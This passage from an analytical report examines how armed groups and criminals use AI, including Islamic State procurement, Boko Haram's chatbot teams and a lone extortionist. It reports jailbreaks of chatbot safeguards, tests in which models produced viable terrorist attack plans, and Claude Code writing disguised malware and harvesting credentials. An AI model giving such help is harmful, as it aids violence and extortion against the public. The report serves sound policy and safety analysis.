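Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found a 24-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test and a threefold fall on another. Roodman and Bye also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Real work needs checking and repeated attempts, so the cost of a finished job has probably fallen more slowly than the cost of a single answer.

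The difference between these estimates hardly matters to an armed group. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, including $500 for AI (these figures are invented). A 13-fold fall in the price of AI saves the group about $460, less than 5 percent of the attack's cost, and a fivefold fall saves $400. Further price falls the following year can save at most another $100. Cheaper AI could matter a great deal to a fraudster who sends millions of messages, because computing makes up a much larger share of the fraudster's costs.

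A group that wants to avoid hosted services can run a model on its own machine. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

### Running a campaign on cheap hardware

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, tried to work out how much computing a criminal or propagandist would need. Puri first collected test results for more than 5,000 downloadable language models and looked at how large a model had to be to reach a given average score on six tests. The size needed to score 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. The best model in the collection scored only 52 percent, so the result shows that small models are reaching moderate ability but doesn't show that they match the frontier.

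He then took four real cases and estimated what it would take to repeat them with models of under 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model):

- a 2015 email fraud in which criminals posing as employees cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million
- a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets over two weeks around the Brexit referendum
- telephone fraud using a cloned voice
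- the mass production of fake nude images for extortion

Puri broke each campaign into steps, such as writing an email or generating an image, and measured the computing each step used on a V100, an older data-centre chip. For the Ubiquiti case, he assumed about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks. He ran the calculation many times with different numbers of messages, message lengths and model sizes, then widened the range tenfold at each end in case he had missed anything that would raise or lower it.

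For every campaign, a single V100 GPU or high-end Apple desktop chip could handle much of the estimated range of computing needs. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the highest estimates. Governments can't easily prevent such campaigns by restricting chips, because ordinary work uses more computing than the campaigns do. One protein-structure prediction experiment used enough computing to produce hundreds of millions of fake images, posts or voice clips.

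The simulation leaves out most of what makes such campaigns difficult. It assumes the email fraudsters have already got into the company's accounts. It covers writing 65,000 tweets, but not opening 13,000 accounts and keeping them from being shut down. It also has no victims who might hang up or call the bank. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough. He cites experiments in which small models were persuasive about politics, but his evidence on targeted phishing emails comes from Claude 3.5, a hosted model he thinks small ones have since overtaken.

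The Ubiquiti fraud also took place years before modern chatbots, so the criminals evidently had no trouble writing the emails without them. Puri does show that a shortage of computing won't stop anyone from running a campaign of this size, but the extra money a fraudster would make from such a campaign depends on the steps Puri left out.

### How Islamic State bought its supplies

A group can copy a downloaded model as often as it likes, but it needs another drone each time one crashes. Somebody has to sell the replacement, pay for it and carry it to the front. These steps involve people outside the group and usually leave records.

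Islamic State's purchasing is the best-documented example. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) counted at least 16 companies in at least seven countries that had sold the group drones or related parts. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, identified more than 50 companies in over 20 countries that made or distributed goods the group used in its weapons (*Red Flags and Choke Points*, 2020). The organization's *Tracing the Supply of Components Used in Islamic State IEDs* found that the group's bombs consisted mainly of ordinary commercial goods that needed no export licence. Some parts had left the factory only six months before soldiers recovered them.

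One of the buyers was Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi member of the group who ran companies in Britain. Between October 2014 and August 2015, he and his associates ordered parts from at least nine firms in the United States and Canada, usually paying through PayPal. In December 2014, one of his companies, which sold till systems to restaurants, bought a small jet engine from a German supplier for €2,400.

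In July 2015 the network registered a company that advertised drone surveillance and rockets online, a more plausible cover for buying a jet engine than supplying restaurants. Its directors were fictitious, and so were the employees who discussed technical questions with suppliers by email. Britain's company register did not check at the time whether directors existed, and only began requiring proof of identity in November 2025.

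The buyers had several orders sent to a mobile phone business in Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about 50 km from a border crossing into Islamic State's territory. The same business bought six tonnes of a chemical used mainly in paint from an Istanbul distributor for about $18,000. A second group of related traders was linked to purchases of fertiliser and a food additive, including 78 tonnes of the additive for nearly $200,000. Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that the traders knew they were supplying Islamic State. The traders were useful to it because they were near the border and could gather goods from many sellers before the last stage of the journey. According to a document from Islamic State's border office, smugglers then paid local Turkish officials to let the goods through.

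Most complete drones came by another route. Investigators traced seven captured quadcopters to distributors in Kuwait, Lebanon, Singapore, Turkey and Uzbekistan. The Singapore distributor said that at the peak it sold about 100 a month to a company in Dubai, whose small electronics shop resold them one at a time for cash and kept no customer records. Davis reports in *ISIL's Drone Procurement Network* that Islamic State at one point spent "thousands of dollars a month" on drone equipment, a tiny fraction of what a single province spent on wages.

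### Where the chain broke

The authorities disrupted this supply chain at several points. In April 2015 American journalists photographed porters carrying sacks of fertiliser across the border, and Turkey closed the crossing to a 125-tonne shipment that Islamic State was expecting. That July, after four months of surveillance, Turkish police arrested seven men, including the owner of the phone business and two of his brothers. One brother, released after 17 months, denies that the business ever sold to the group. On 10 December an American airstrike killed Sujan in Raqqa. Within days, police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several of his associates, and federal agents in Maryland arrested a man who had received more than $8,000 from the network for an attack in the United States.

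But Islamic State's drone attacks peaked well over a year later, in the spring of 2017, at between 60 and more than 100 bombings a month. This is weaker evidence than it seems that breaking up a purchasing network achieves little. Rassler thinks many of Sujan's purchases were for a project to counter American drones, not for the quadcopters that dropped bombs. His network also bought from different firms than the ones that sold the nine captured quadcopters investigators had traced by then. The arrests therefore damaged only one of several parts of the supply system.

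A co-author of the 2020 investigation, quoted in Modern Ghana's *Islamic State terrorists used Nazi technology to produce devastating weapons*, said that identifying the buyers sooner could have disrupted the supply chains much earlier in the war. This is most convincing for bulk chemicals, because tonnes of material have to pass through a few traders and crossings, whereas a quadcopter fits in a suitcase and thousands of shops sell them. But the Soufan Center's *Terrorists’ Use of Drones and Other Emerging Technologies* (2018) reports that police in Denmark arrested several people who were trying to buy drones for Islamic State.

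Goods that did arrive were not always useful. Sujan's network bought plans for a larger jet engine in August 2015, and investigators later found an engine of a somewhat different design in Mosul. Its condition suggested that technicians had tried and failed to start it.

### Sponsors and captured stocks

A state sponsor saves a group most of the trouble of getting money and materials. Hizballah had Iran's backing, so it didn't need to pose as a restaurant supplier to get materials. Sponsored groups still have trouble with delivery. In 2005 Israeli intelligence broke up a cell that was trying to move drone technology from the United Arab Emirates to Hamas, according to CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal published at the US Military Academy. The journal also reports that some groups without a state sponsor fell behind Islamic State because they lacked resources.

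Islamic State also seized workshops, explosives and weapons in the cities and bases it captured, and Rassler considers these gains critical to the size of its drone programme. But captured stocks run out, and Conflict Armament Research concluded that the group relied heavily on new supplies from outside its territory until at least 2016.

Access to weapons explains much of the difference between what Islamic State could do in Mosul and what a small cell can do in a peaceful country, even though both can buy the same drone. Stratfor's *When Drones Attack* (2018) argued that the difficulty of obtaining or making munitions would limit drone attacks more than the drones themselves would. AI might help with planning, but it doesn't supply munitions.

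### What controls on materials do

Governments limit access to dangerous materials mainly by licensing buyers, making sellers check their customers, and requiring reports of suspicious orders. The European Union's 2019 regulation on chemicals that can be used in explosives does all three. Members of the public need a licence to buy some substances and can't buy others at all. Sellers have to verify each customer's identity and occupation, and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

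These rules restrict the sale itself, so advice doesn't remove them. A chatbot can explain the licence form and suggest what a farmer would write on it, but it can't provide the farm. Some attackers do acquire a farm, or the appearance of one. The Norwegian who bombed Oslo in 2011 had registered a farming company, which gave him a reason to order fertiliser. Norwegian customs had passed his name to the security police over a small order from Poland, but the police did not act on it before the attack.

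Governments often introduce controls late. Turkey began requiring stricter identification of buyers and regular sales reports for high-strength fertiliser in October 2015, months after the photographs from the border, and suspended domestic sales in June 2016 after a series of car bombings. The United Arab Emirates introduced individual registration of drones in May 2017, when Islamic State's campaign was at its height. It is hard to tell how much either country's rules reduced Islamic State's supplies, because the group was losing territory at the same time.

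The goods are also difficult to control because they have legitimate uses. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Profit-Minded Suppliers* notes that companies legally ship tonnes of fertiliser around the world for farming, so no government can treat every order as a threat. A group may also find substitutes, as Islamic State did when its preferred materials ran low. Controls are therefore better at making an attack more expensive, slower and more likely to be discovered than at making it impossible.

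### Forged paperwork and better inspection

AI could make some of these checks easier to pass. It can search for suppliers in languages the buyer doesn't speak, write a plausible technical enquiry, and produce invoices and websites that match. Arnold (2026), in *Algorithms of evasion*, warns that mass-produced fraudulent documents could overwhelm inspectors who rely on manual review or fixed rules. Arnold writes mainly about states such as North Korea and Iran, which have whole organizations for evading sanctions. A small group would gain less from mass-produced forgeries because it has fewer shipments.

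Islamic State's record suggests that better paperwork would be of limited help. Its invented employees were already convincing enough to get orders accepted. The orders looked suspicious afterwards because the goods did not fit the businesses buying or paying for them. A phone shop bought six tonnes of an industrial chemical, and a luxury car-hire firm in Istanbul paid more than $18,000 for motion-control equipment that a British company had ordered. AI can invent a better story for the buyer, but the goods still have to go to a real address near where the group wants them.

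Inspectors can use AI to look for these mismatches across many companies' records, but real cases are so rare that false alarms can far outnumber them. Suppose (again with invented figures) that 20 of a million orders are for an armed group, and that a screening system catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would find 18 of the 20, along with about 10,000 innocent orders, so only about one alert in 560 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would improve this to about one in 57, which an investigator could manage. Comparing payer, buyer and delivery address might bring that kind of improvement.

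Arnold recommends that governments consider "safe harbour" rules, which generally protect organizations from penalties, for AI models used against weapons proliferation. The models would also need records, which are often missing. Until 2018 the Istanbul distributor didn't record which batch went to which customer. The Chinese manufacturer described the quadcopters it shipped to Dubai as digital cameras. Better record-keeping rules may therefore help inspectors as much as better AI.

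### Whether AI brings in money

AI could also raise a group's income. In *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models*, a briefing for the British defence think tank RUSI, Blazakis (2026) distinguishes direct uses of AI, such as writing appeals for donations, from indirect ones, such as fraud, theft by hacking and hiding the proceeds. He argues that AI removes much of the cost of producing propaganda tailored to different donors. A group could quickly produce appeals in several languages, or invent a charity and grateful beneficiaries for it.

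Terrorists' use of AI to finance themselves is still mostly a possibility. Blazakis writes that confirmed public examples of direct AI-enabled terrorist financing "remain limited". The clearest cases he cites involve states. North Korean hackers have used AI-generated content in targeted phishing, and Iranian operators have used ChatGPT to deceive their targets. Criminals have also used deepfakes to try to get past identity checks at financial technology companies, and terrorists could do the same.

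Blazakis also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for fundraising material for Hamas and, under the pretext of writing a novel, for businesses suited to laundering drug money in a particular county in New Jersey. All three refused both requests. As he says, this is a very limited test, because a real fundraiser would pose as a humanitarian charity and wouldn't mention Hamas. A fundraiser could also use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The test also could not show whether AI-written appeals raise more money than the ones groups already write.

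Alexe (2026) writes in *Agentic Smurfing* that by late 2025 Islamic State's Afghan branch and fundraising networks linked to Hamas had begun moving cryptocurrency in more automated, high-frequency patterns. She also writes that AI agents can split large donations into many tiny payments. But simple scripts have long been able to do this, so a more automated pattern doesn't show that a group is using AI. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Terrorist Use of Hybrid Threat Finance Networks* (2026) finds that groups combine traditional finance with digital assets to hide the flow of funds, which doesn't require AI either.

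AI barely affects how most large armed groups get their income. Comsure's *MAT says comprehensive update on the FATF terrorist financing typologies report* summarizes work by the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets rules against money laundering, and lists natural resources, extortion, smuggling and the abuse of charities as sources of income. In the Deir ez-Zor budget, nearly all the income came from confiscated property, oil and gas, and taxes. A group collects these by controlling territory and threatening the people who live there. Donations and online fraud matter more to small groups without territory, so these groups have the most to gain from using AI to raise money. Criminals who specialize in ransomware can earn far more.

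Extra income helps a group only if a lack of money is holding it back. Islamic State's Deir ez-Zor province took in about $8.4 million in one month, about $2.8 million more than it spent. A few months later, Islamic State still couldn't get 125 tonnes of fertiliser across the border.

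## What armed groups have done with AI so far

The fullest account of an armed group using frontier AI is about Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeastern Nigeria, which got much of its AI training and equipment from Islamic State. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The insurgency's two rival factions are JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which received 13 drone trainers in late 2024.

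Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge University, published a study of both factions in July 2026, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, whose title comes from a former commander. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. She had studied the group for almost a decade, but she says in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she still had to build a lot of trust before people would open up about AI.

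ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security, describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. They described AI use in 2023 and 2024, and one could speak about 2025, according to the AFP report *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, published by eNCA. Most of the advice therefore came from models weaker than the ones in the Boston laboratory trial. The group used public chatbots, the easiest route to frontier AI, and the interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

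### Teams for asking questions

Former members of both factions described dedicated AI teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International. The teams worked behind the front line. They asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, and trained commanders. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots and had to pass their questions up. Leaders restricted access to trusted operators to keep oversight, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026).

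In Horowitz's terms, this took very little reorganization. No commander had to give up a decision, and an AI team resembled the specialized units both factions already had. ISS Africa's *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* describes one such unit, an internal police service whose agents also collect intelligence. HSToday adds that having a team makes the capability more durable than the knowledge of any single member.

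Boko Haram's use of AI created work for up to 20 more members, although AI could in principle let a secret group manage with fewer. Boko Haram could absorb them because it is a large insurgency with remote camps, where a few extra people add little to the risk of exposure. A cell of five in a European city couldn't add that many people, but it wouldn't need to, because one member with a phone could ask all the questions.

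### What Islamic State supplied

Islamic State operatives began training ISWAP in AI in about 2023, in person and online, and supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), a former commander recalls a workshop where dozens of members sat around a big screen while foreigners they called "the white guys" showed them how to use chatbots. The commander saw OpenAI's logo there for the first time. Another session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory. Former JAS members said their faction got its training through different jihadist contacts.

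If these dates are right, the training reached Nigeria within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Armed drones took about eight years to reach the country. Unlike drones, chatbots need no spare parts, and a trainer can demonstrate one with a laptop and a projector.

The subscriptions probably had little monetary value to the group. A standard one cost about $20 a month at the time, so ten would have cost $2,400 a year, which is trivial for an insurgency. Paying a foreign company from a camp in the bush and keeping the account open are harder, and the contacts outside Nigeria helped with both. The trainers also saved the group time, because a commander who has never seen a chatbot doesn't know what to ask it, even though most people learn to use one without a teacher.

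AI also brought ISWAP into more contact with outsiders. The group received foreign visitors, gathered its commanders in one room, and opened accounts with companies that can keep records. A group that has finished its training may need less of this. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, suggests that future AI could instead make plotters harder to detect by reducing their need to contact others for support.

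### Captured weapons, bombs and reviews of battles

Former members said they used AI to identify and maintain military hardware they had seized, and to work out why a weapon had failed. This is probably where the chatbots helped most. A group that captures a weapon in a raid doesn't get the manual and instructor that an army gets when it buys one. It may not even know what the weapon is called, which makes a search engine of limited use. AI can supply the name and basic instructions, though the group still has to find ammunition and parts.

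They also credited AI with more powerful explosives, new types of device, and better explosives for their drones. Boko Haram was already good at making bombs, and it bombed the United Nations building in Abuja in 2011, more than a decade before it could have used a chatbot. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one former fighter on the attraction: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." His comment explains why fighters would want AI's help, but it does not show how often the answers were accurate.

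The group also used AI to review its battles. A former fighter recalled an attack in which 60 of the 200 men sent were killed, and said the group had learned from AI that sending only 20 sometimes makes sense. It might have learned this from the losses alone, and insurgents had been fighting in small units for generations. AI may have helped by giving commanders an outside opinion, since a subordinate takes a risk when he tells his commander that he sent too many men.

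Juelich accepts that the group already had the internet and experienced commanders, but she thinks a chatbot adds something new by giving step-by-step instructions and answering specific questions.

### The motorcycle jump

The most detailed case in the study concerns the trenches that Nigerian soldiers dig around their bases. After a trench stopped an ISWAP assault by motorcycle, some of the fighters, who had seen a film in which motorcycles jump over bridges, asked a chatbot how to do it. Dexter Ingram recounts in *The handler was the app* that they described their motorcycles and the distance they needed to clear, and that the chatbot gave them steps to follow.

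By Ingram's account, mechanics then tuned the motorcycles, and the riders made practice trenches with fire and broken glass at the bottom and trained until they could get across. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight mastered the jump. A former member said they were able to make the jump the next time they attacked.

Without the chatbot's advice, the group would have needed a stunt rider or more trial and error to work out how to set up the motorcycles and ride them. The idea came from the film, and the group still needed motorcycles, mechanics, somewhere to practise undisturbed, and men willing to keep jumping after others had died. The riders had to learn the jump by practising it, and more than two died for every one who learned it. Some of those deaths were due to the fire and glass, which the group seems to have added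 itself. A human instructor watching the jumps would probably have changed something well before the eighteenth death, but a chatbot can only do that if someone tells it what happened.

It is unclear what the group gained. According to Ingram, the fighters took the base. The AI Incident Database tentatively matches the episode to an attack on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024, because a Nigerian newspaper reported that motorcyclists crossed defensive trenches there. The newspaper report doesn't mention AI, and in its headline the state governor praises the army for a "decisive defeat" of Boko Haram. The governor had an incentive to claim victory, and the match may be wrong. If the match and the governor's account are both right, the eight trained riders crossed a trench, but their side lost the battle.

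The group might also have come to rely on motorcycles without AI. ISWAP raided Buni Gari by motorcycle in the spring of 2025, and Jamestown Foundation's *ISWAP Raids in Northeastern Nigeria Upset Regional Status Quo* calls this a noticeable shift from the heavier vehicles the group had used against large bases. Islamic State's branch in the Sahel had already fought from motorcycles, and the two branches were in contact. Jumping a trench is a more unusual skill, but motocross riders had been filming themselves doing it for years.

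### How much the interviews can show

Juelich's interviewees were recalling events from one to three years earlier. UNIDIR's *Boko Haram Mapping an Evolving Armed Constellation* (2024), an earlier study of the same factions, used interviews with some two dozen people who had left only ten days to a month before. Former fighters may also exaggerate what they knew, or overstate how much AI was used when an interviewer asks about it.

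The group allowed only selected people to use the chatbots, so many members would have known about an answer only from the person who passed it down. A commander who says that AI recommended a tactic may be repeating what the AI team told him, and the team had an interest in seeming useful.

The accounts are therefore more reliable about how the groups organized their use of AI than about what it achieved. Someone who sat in a room with a projector and 30 other commanders is unlikely to be mistaken about it, and members of two rival factions described similar arrangements. It is harder for a witness to judge whether AI made a bomb stronger, because even someone who saw a bigger explosion can't know what the same bomb-makers would have built without the chatbot.

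No one has published records of the conversations, which would help a great deal. The companies may still hold some. In statements to the Washington Examiner, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic confirmed or denied that the group had accounts. OpenAI pointed to its ban on terrorist activity and its ability to disable accounts, and Anthropic to its automated safeguards and threat intelligence teams. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, said interviews like Juelich's are "not perfect" on their own but could become very valuable when combined with what companies and intelligence agencies know.

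There is also no comparison with a similar group that lacked AI. ISWAP was on a major offensive by the spring of 2025, but it had several advantages besides AI. Islamic State had sent it drone trainers at about the same time as the AI trainers. The factions usually spy before they attack, and ISS Africa describes agents who have infiltrated communities to gather information. Juelich thinks similar AI training has probably reached other Islamic State branches too, so they probably can't provide the comparison.

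Juelich didn't set out to measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and according to HSToday she doesn't claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. But a passage of her report that ASIS International quotes goes further, crediting several simultaneous improvements with enabling coordinated drone attacks at multiple sites, which no single improvement could have done. The interviews support the more modest position much better, because people came to teach the group, which is an obvious explanation for its progress with drones.

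Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that her interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. He calls AI a "force multiplier" in Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), where he says it makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism.

### Whether it would still work

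Former members said trained users could sometimes get past the chatbots' safeguards. AI companies told The New York Times that their models' safeguards had improved significantly since 2024, the year most of the accounts describe. This is plausible, and Juelich didn't test newer models, so nothing in the interviews contradicts it.

Tests on newer models give the companies only partial support. Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, gave AI models prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, and the models fully refused just 57 percent of the time. They declined about 80 percent of the prompts about explosives, according to The New York Times. Juelich recounts that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for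 terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. These tests measure what a model will write. Investigators can judge a plan viable without having to recruit anyone or buy anything, and a plan to attack a crowded place may contain little that an attacker couldn't think of himself.

According to Breaking Defense (2026), AI laboratories have hired staff and funded outside groups to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but have done relatively little about conventional attacks, even though explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorism. Boko Haram's reported use of AI was entirely conventional, although some former members recalled an interest in mass-casualty weapons.

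### Attacks in which AI was present

Outside Nigeria, the documented cases mostly involve one or two people, and the evidence is often better because police have the attackers' phones. This evidence shows fairly reliably that an attacker used AI while preparing. But AI mattered only if the attack would have been less likely, later or less deadly without it.

On 1 January 2025, a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans and killed 14 people. A report by the research institute MEMRI, quoted in The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025), counts this as a case of AI use because he wore Meta's AI-enabled smart glasses while preparing and carrying out the attack. According to the FBI, he had used the glasses to film the street on an earlier visit. He could have filmed it equally well with a phone, and he did not need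 AI to drive the truck.

On the same day, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, causing minor injuries to seven people. The driver had shot himself just before the explosion. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said the answers contained only publicly available information. ChatGPT may have saved him some searching, but as a serving soldier in the US Army's special forces, he already had more relevant training than almost any other attacker.

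The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May is a stronger candidate. The explosion killed the bomber and injured four other people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, and he had no comparable military background. AI may have helped with the skill he lacked, but prosecutors also charged another man with shipping him large amounts of material.

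In the best-known British case, a chatbot encouraged the attacker rather than instructing him. Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after discussing the plan with a chatbot companion. He seems to have formed the intention before he started using the chatbot, since he had applied earlier that year for jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family, but the chatbot may have strengthened his resolve.

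Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the UK government, treated this as the only known case of a chatbot conversing with someone about planning an attack. His report appeared in July 2025, and Nair reported for LADbible that he said the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown". By then, American investigators had described chatbot use in the Las Vegas and Palm Springs cases. Those cases count if looking something up with a chatbot is enough, but they may not if the AI has to have enabled the attack.

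Counts of cases have the same problem. Broekaert and Webber, who keep a database of plots and attacks in which AI played some part in the planning, found a significant increase in 2025. According to Small Wars Journal, the plotters used AI to learn, to picture the attack, and to refine their tactics in conversation. Some increase would have occurred even if AI were useless to them, because more people were using chatbots. Suppose that 30 percent of people of a typical plotter's age used a chatbot regularly in one year and 45 percent did in the next (invented figures). If plotters used chatbots at the same rate as others their age, the share of plots involving a chatbot would rise by half, even if AI changed none of the outcomes.

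A better test would compare plots that used AI with plots that did not, on how far they got, how long they took and how many people they involved. This comparison could still mislead, because police find chatbot logs more easily when they have caught the plotter, so failed plots would be overrepresented among the known cases of AI use.

### The older view, that it is mostly propaganda

Until recently, most specialists thought militants used AI largely for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment. A June 2025 GNET article described AI use by terrorist groups in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication", and cited a report that ISWAP used it to edit videos and written messages. If Juelich's interviewees are right, ISWAP had by then been receiving operational training for about two years.

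Specialists could easily have missed this because they had inferred what groups did with AI mostly from online forums and Telegram channels. Propaganda turns up there because groups make it to be seen, but asking an AI about a jammed weapon leaves no public trace. The earlier view therefore partly reflected which uses outsiders could see.

Juelich's own sample is biased toward operational uses, because she interviewed commanders and technical specialists, who would know about weapons and raids but might know little about a media department. Her interviews show that Boko Haram also used AI for operations, but they can't show that this was more common than using it for propaganda.

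Sceptics can still reasonably argue that AI's effects have been modest. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, a May 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center, found limited evidence that generative AI makes terrorists much more capable in operations. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published that July, predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses and that the overall result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Nearly everything the former members described fits that forecast. They were already building bombs, raiding bases and capturing weapons, and they credited AI with helping them do so somewhat better.

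Broekaert and Clarke warn against assuming that militants adopt new technology both quickly and skilfully. Boko Haram seems to have adopted AI quickly, but the deaths at the practice trench make its skill more doubtful. However, its AI teams were using models from 2023 and 2024, and people who have already learned to put their problems to a chatbot can switch to a better one without more training.

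## Cybercrime: where fewer physical limits apply

ISWAP lost eighteen fighters learning one motorcycle jump, whereas a criminal whose program fails can correct it and try again the same afternoon without anyone getting hurt. The tools of online crime are software, so they cost nothing to copy and almost nothing to practice with, and customs officers can't stop them at a border. Coding also suits AI agents because they can test their own work. Online crime is therefore the hardest test of the idea that bottlenecks limit what groups can do with AI. If nothing holds criminals back here, the idea may apply only to physical activities.

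Ransomware criminals demand money to unlock a victim's files or to keep stolen files private. They still have to choose victims who can pay, get into their systems, and keep access long enough to find something valuable. Then they have to persuade the victim to pay, launder the payment, and avoid arrest. Choosing victims and getting in are mostly technical work, but getting paid and avoiding arrest depend on other people, including the victim's lawyers, the staff of cryptocurrency exchanges, and the police.

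### The hacking tools that leaked in 2017

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers said it had hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA), and put them up for auction. Almost nobody bid. On 14 April 2017 the group published many of them online, where anyone could download them for free. The best known, EternalBlue, could take over a Windows computer across a network without its user doing anything. The NSA had reportedly used it for years.

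Others quickly started using the leaked tools. Within about ten days, researchers scanning the internet found tens of thousands of computers infected with a companion tool to EternalBlue. By early May, criminals were using EternalBlue itself to install Adylkuzz, a program that secretly used victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency.

WannaCry struck on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. It spread by itself, locked files and demanded $300 in bitcoin. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. The National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England, and the health department later put the cost at £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

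The WannaCry attackers had one of the best hacking tools in the world but collected only about $140,000, less than a dollar per infected computer. Victims were all sent to the same three bitcoin addresses, so the attackers had no easy way to tell who had paid. Experts soon advised victims that paying was unlikely to get their files back.

That June, Russian military intelligence used the leaked tools in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. NotPetya looked like ransomware but had no working way to restore files, so it was not really meant to make money. States carried out the two most destructive attacks, although they needed the leak least. Ordinary criminals did less damage but made more money. The security company Proofpoint estimated that Smominru, a network of more than half a million hijacked computers,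 had generated about $3 million in cryptocurrency by January 2018, mainly because it drew little attention.

Patching limited the damage a good deal. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, a month before the leak, apparently because the NSA had warned it. EternalBlue didn't work on patched computers, and the National Audit Office found that every infected health organization in England had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. NotPetya could still reach patched computers with passwords it stole from other machines on the same network. EternalBlue also kept working on computers that hadn't been updated, and a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in August 2018.

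The leak only partly supports the bottleneck argument. A lack of organization kept WannaCry's income tiny, but it did not protect hospitals from the attack. An attacker who wants to cause damage does not need to negotiate ransoms or launder money.

### A ransomware gang as a firm

Criminals who want a steady income need more than a tool. The best evidence of what else they need comes from the leaked internal chats of Conti, a mostly Russian-speaking ransomware gang. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimates that Conti took at least $180 million in 2021. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the gang declared its support for the Russian government. Two days later, someone with access to Conti's servers, apparently a Ukrainian, began publishing the chats, which came to well over 100,000 messages.

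The journalist Brian Krebs read Conti's leaked internal messages and found that the group was organised like a company. It had between 65 and just over 100 salaried staff, most of whom earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month for a five-day week. They included programmers, testers, system administrators and people who broke into networks, and a personnel department recruited through ordinary Russian job sites. Other staff looked up victims' revenues in commercial databases to decide how much to demand. Check Point, a security company, found that negotiators worked on commission, managers fined people for poor work, and there was an employee of the month. Some staff seem not to have known at first that they were working for criminals.

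Conti's staff complained a lot about late wages, dull tasks and managers who didn't answer. A few days before the leak, one manager told staff that the boss had disappeared and there was no money for salaries, and asked them to take two or three months off. Conti still attacked Costa Rica's government that April, and the country declared a national emergency in May. But the gang closed down soon afterwards, and its members moved to other gangs. Its declaration of support for Russia had reportedly made victims afraid that paying would break sanctions.

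A hundred people at $2,000 a month cost $2.4 million a year, or about 1.3 percent of Conti's 2021 revenue. Software that did all their work for free would barely have changed the gang's profits. It would help somebody far more if they could never have recruited, paid and supervised a hundred people.

AI would also be useful for tedious work that people tend to quit. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), Ben Collier and colleagues used interviews and posts from criminal forums to study people who run the servers and services that other criminals rent. These people spent much of their time on maintenance and customer complaints, and some quit out of boredom. An AI agent wouldn't quit out of boredom or leak a group's internal chats out of anger about a war.

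### One operator and an AI agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a single criminal who worked without such a company. This person used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, to steal data from at least 17 organizations (by Anthropic's count) within a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions, government bodies and a defence contractor. The criminal threatened to publish the data, without locking any files, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 from each victim, occasionally more.

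Claude did much of the work that Conti had divided among departments.

| Conti's staff | What Claude did for the lone operator |
|---|---|
| People who looked for victims | Scanned thousands of remote-access systems and sorted the results by country |
| People who broke into networks | Searched networks, collected passwords and gave advice during live break-ins |
| Programmers | Wrote malicious software and disguised it from antivirus programs |
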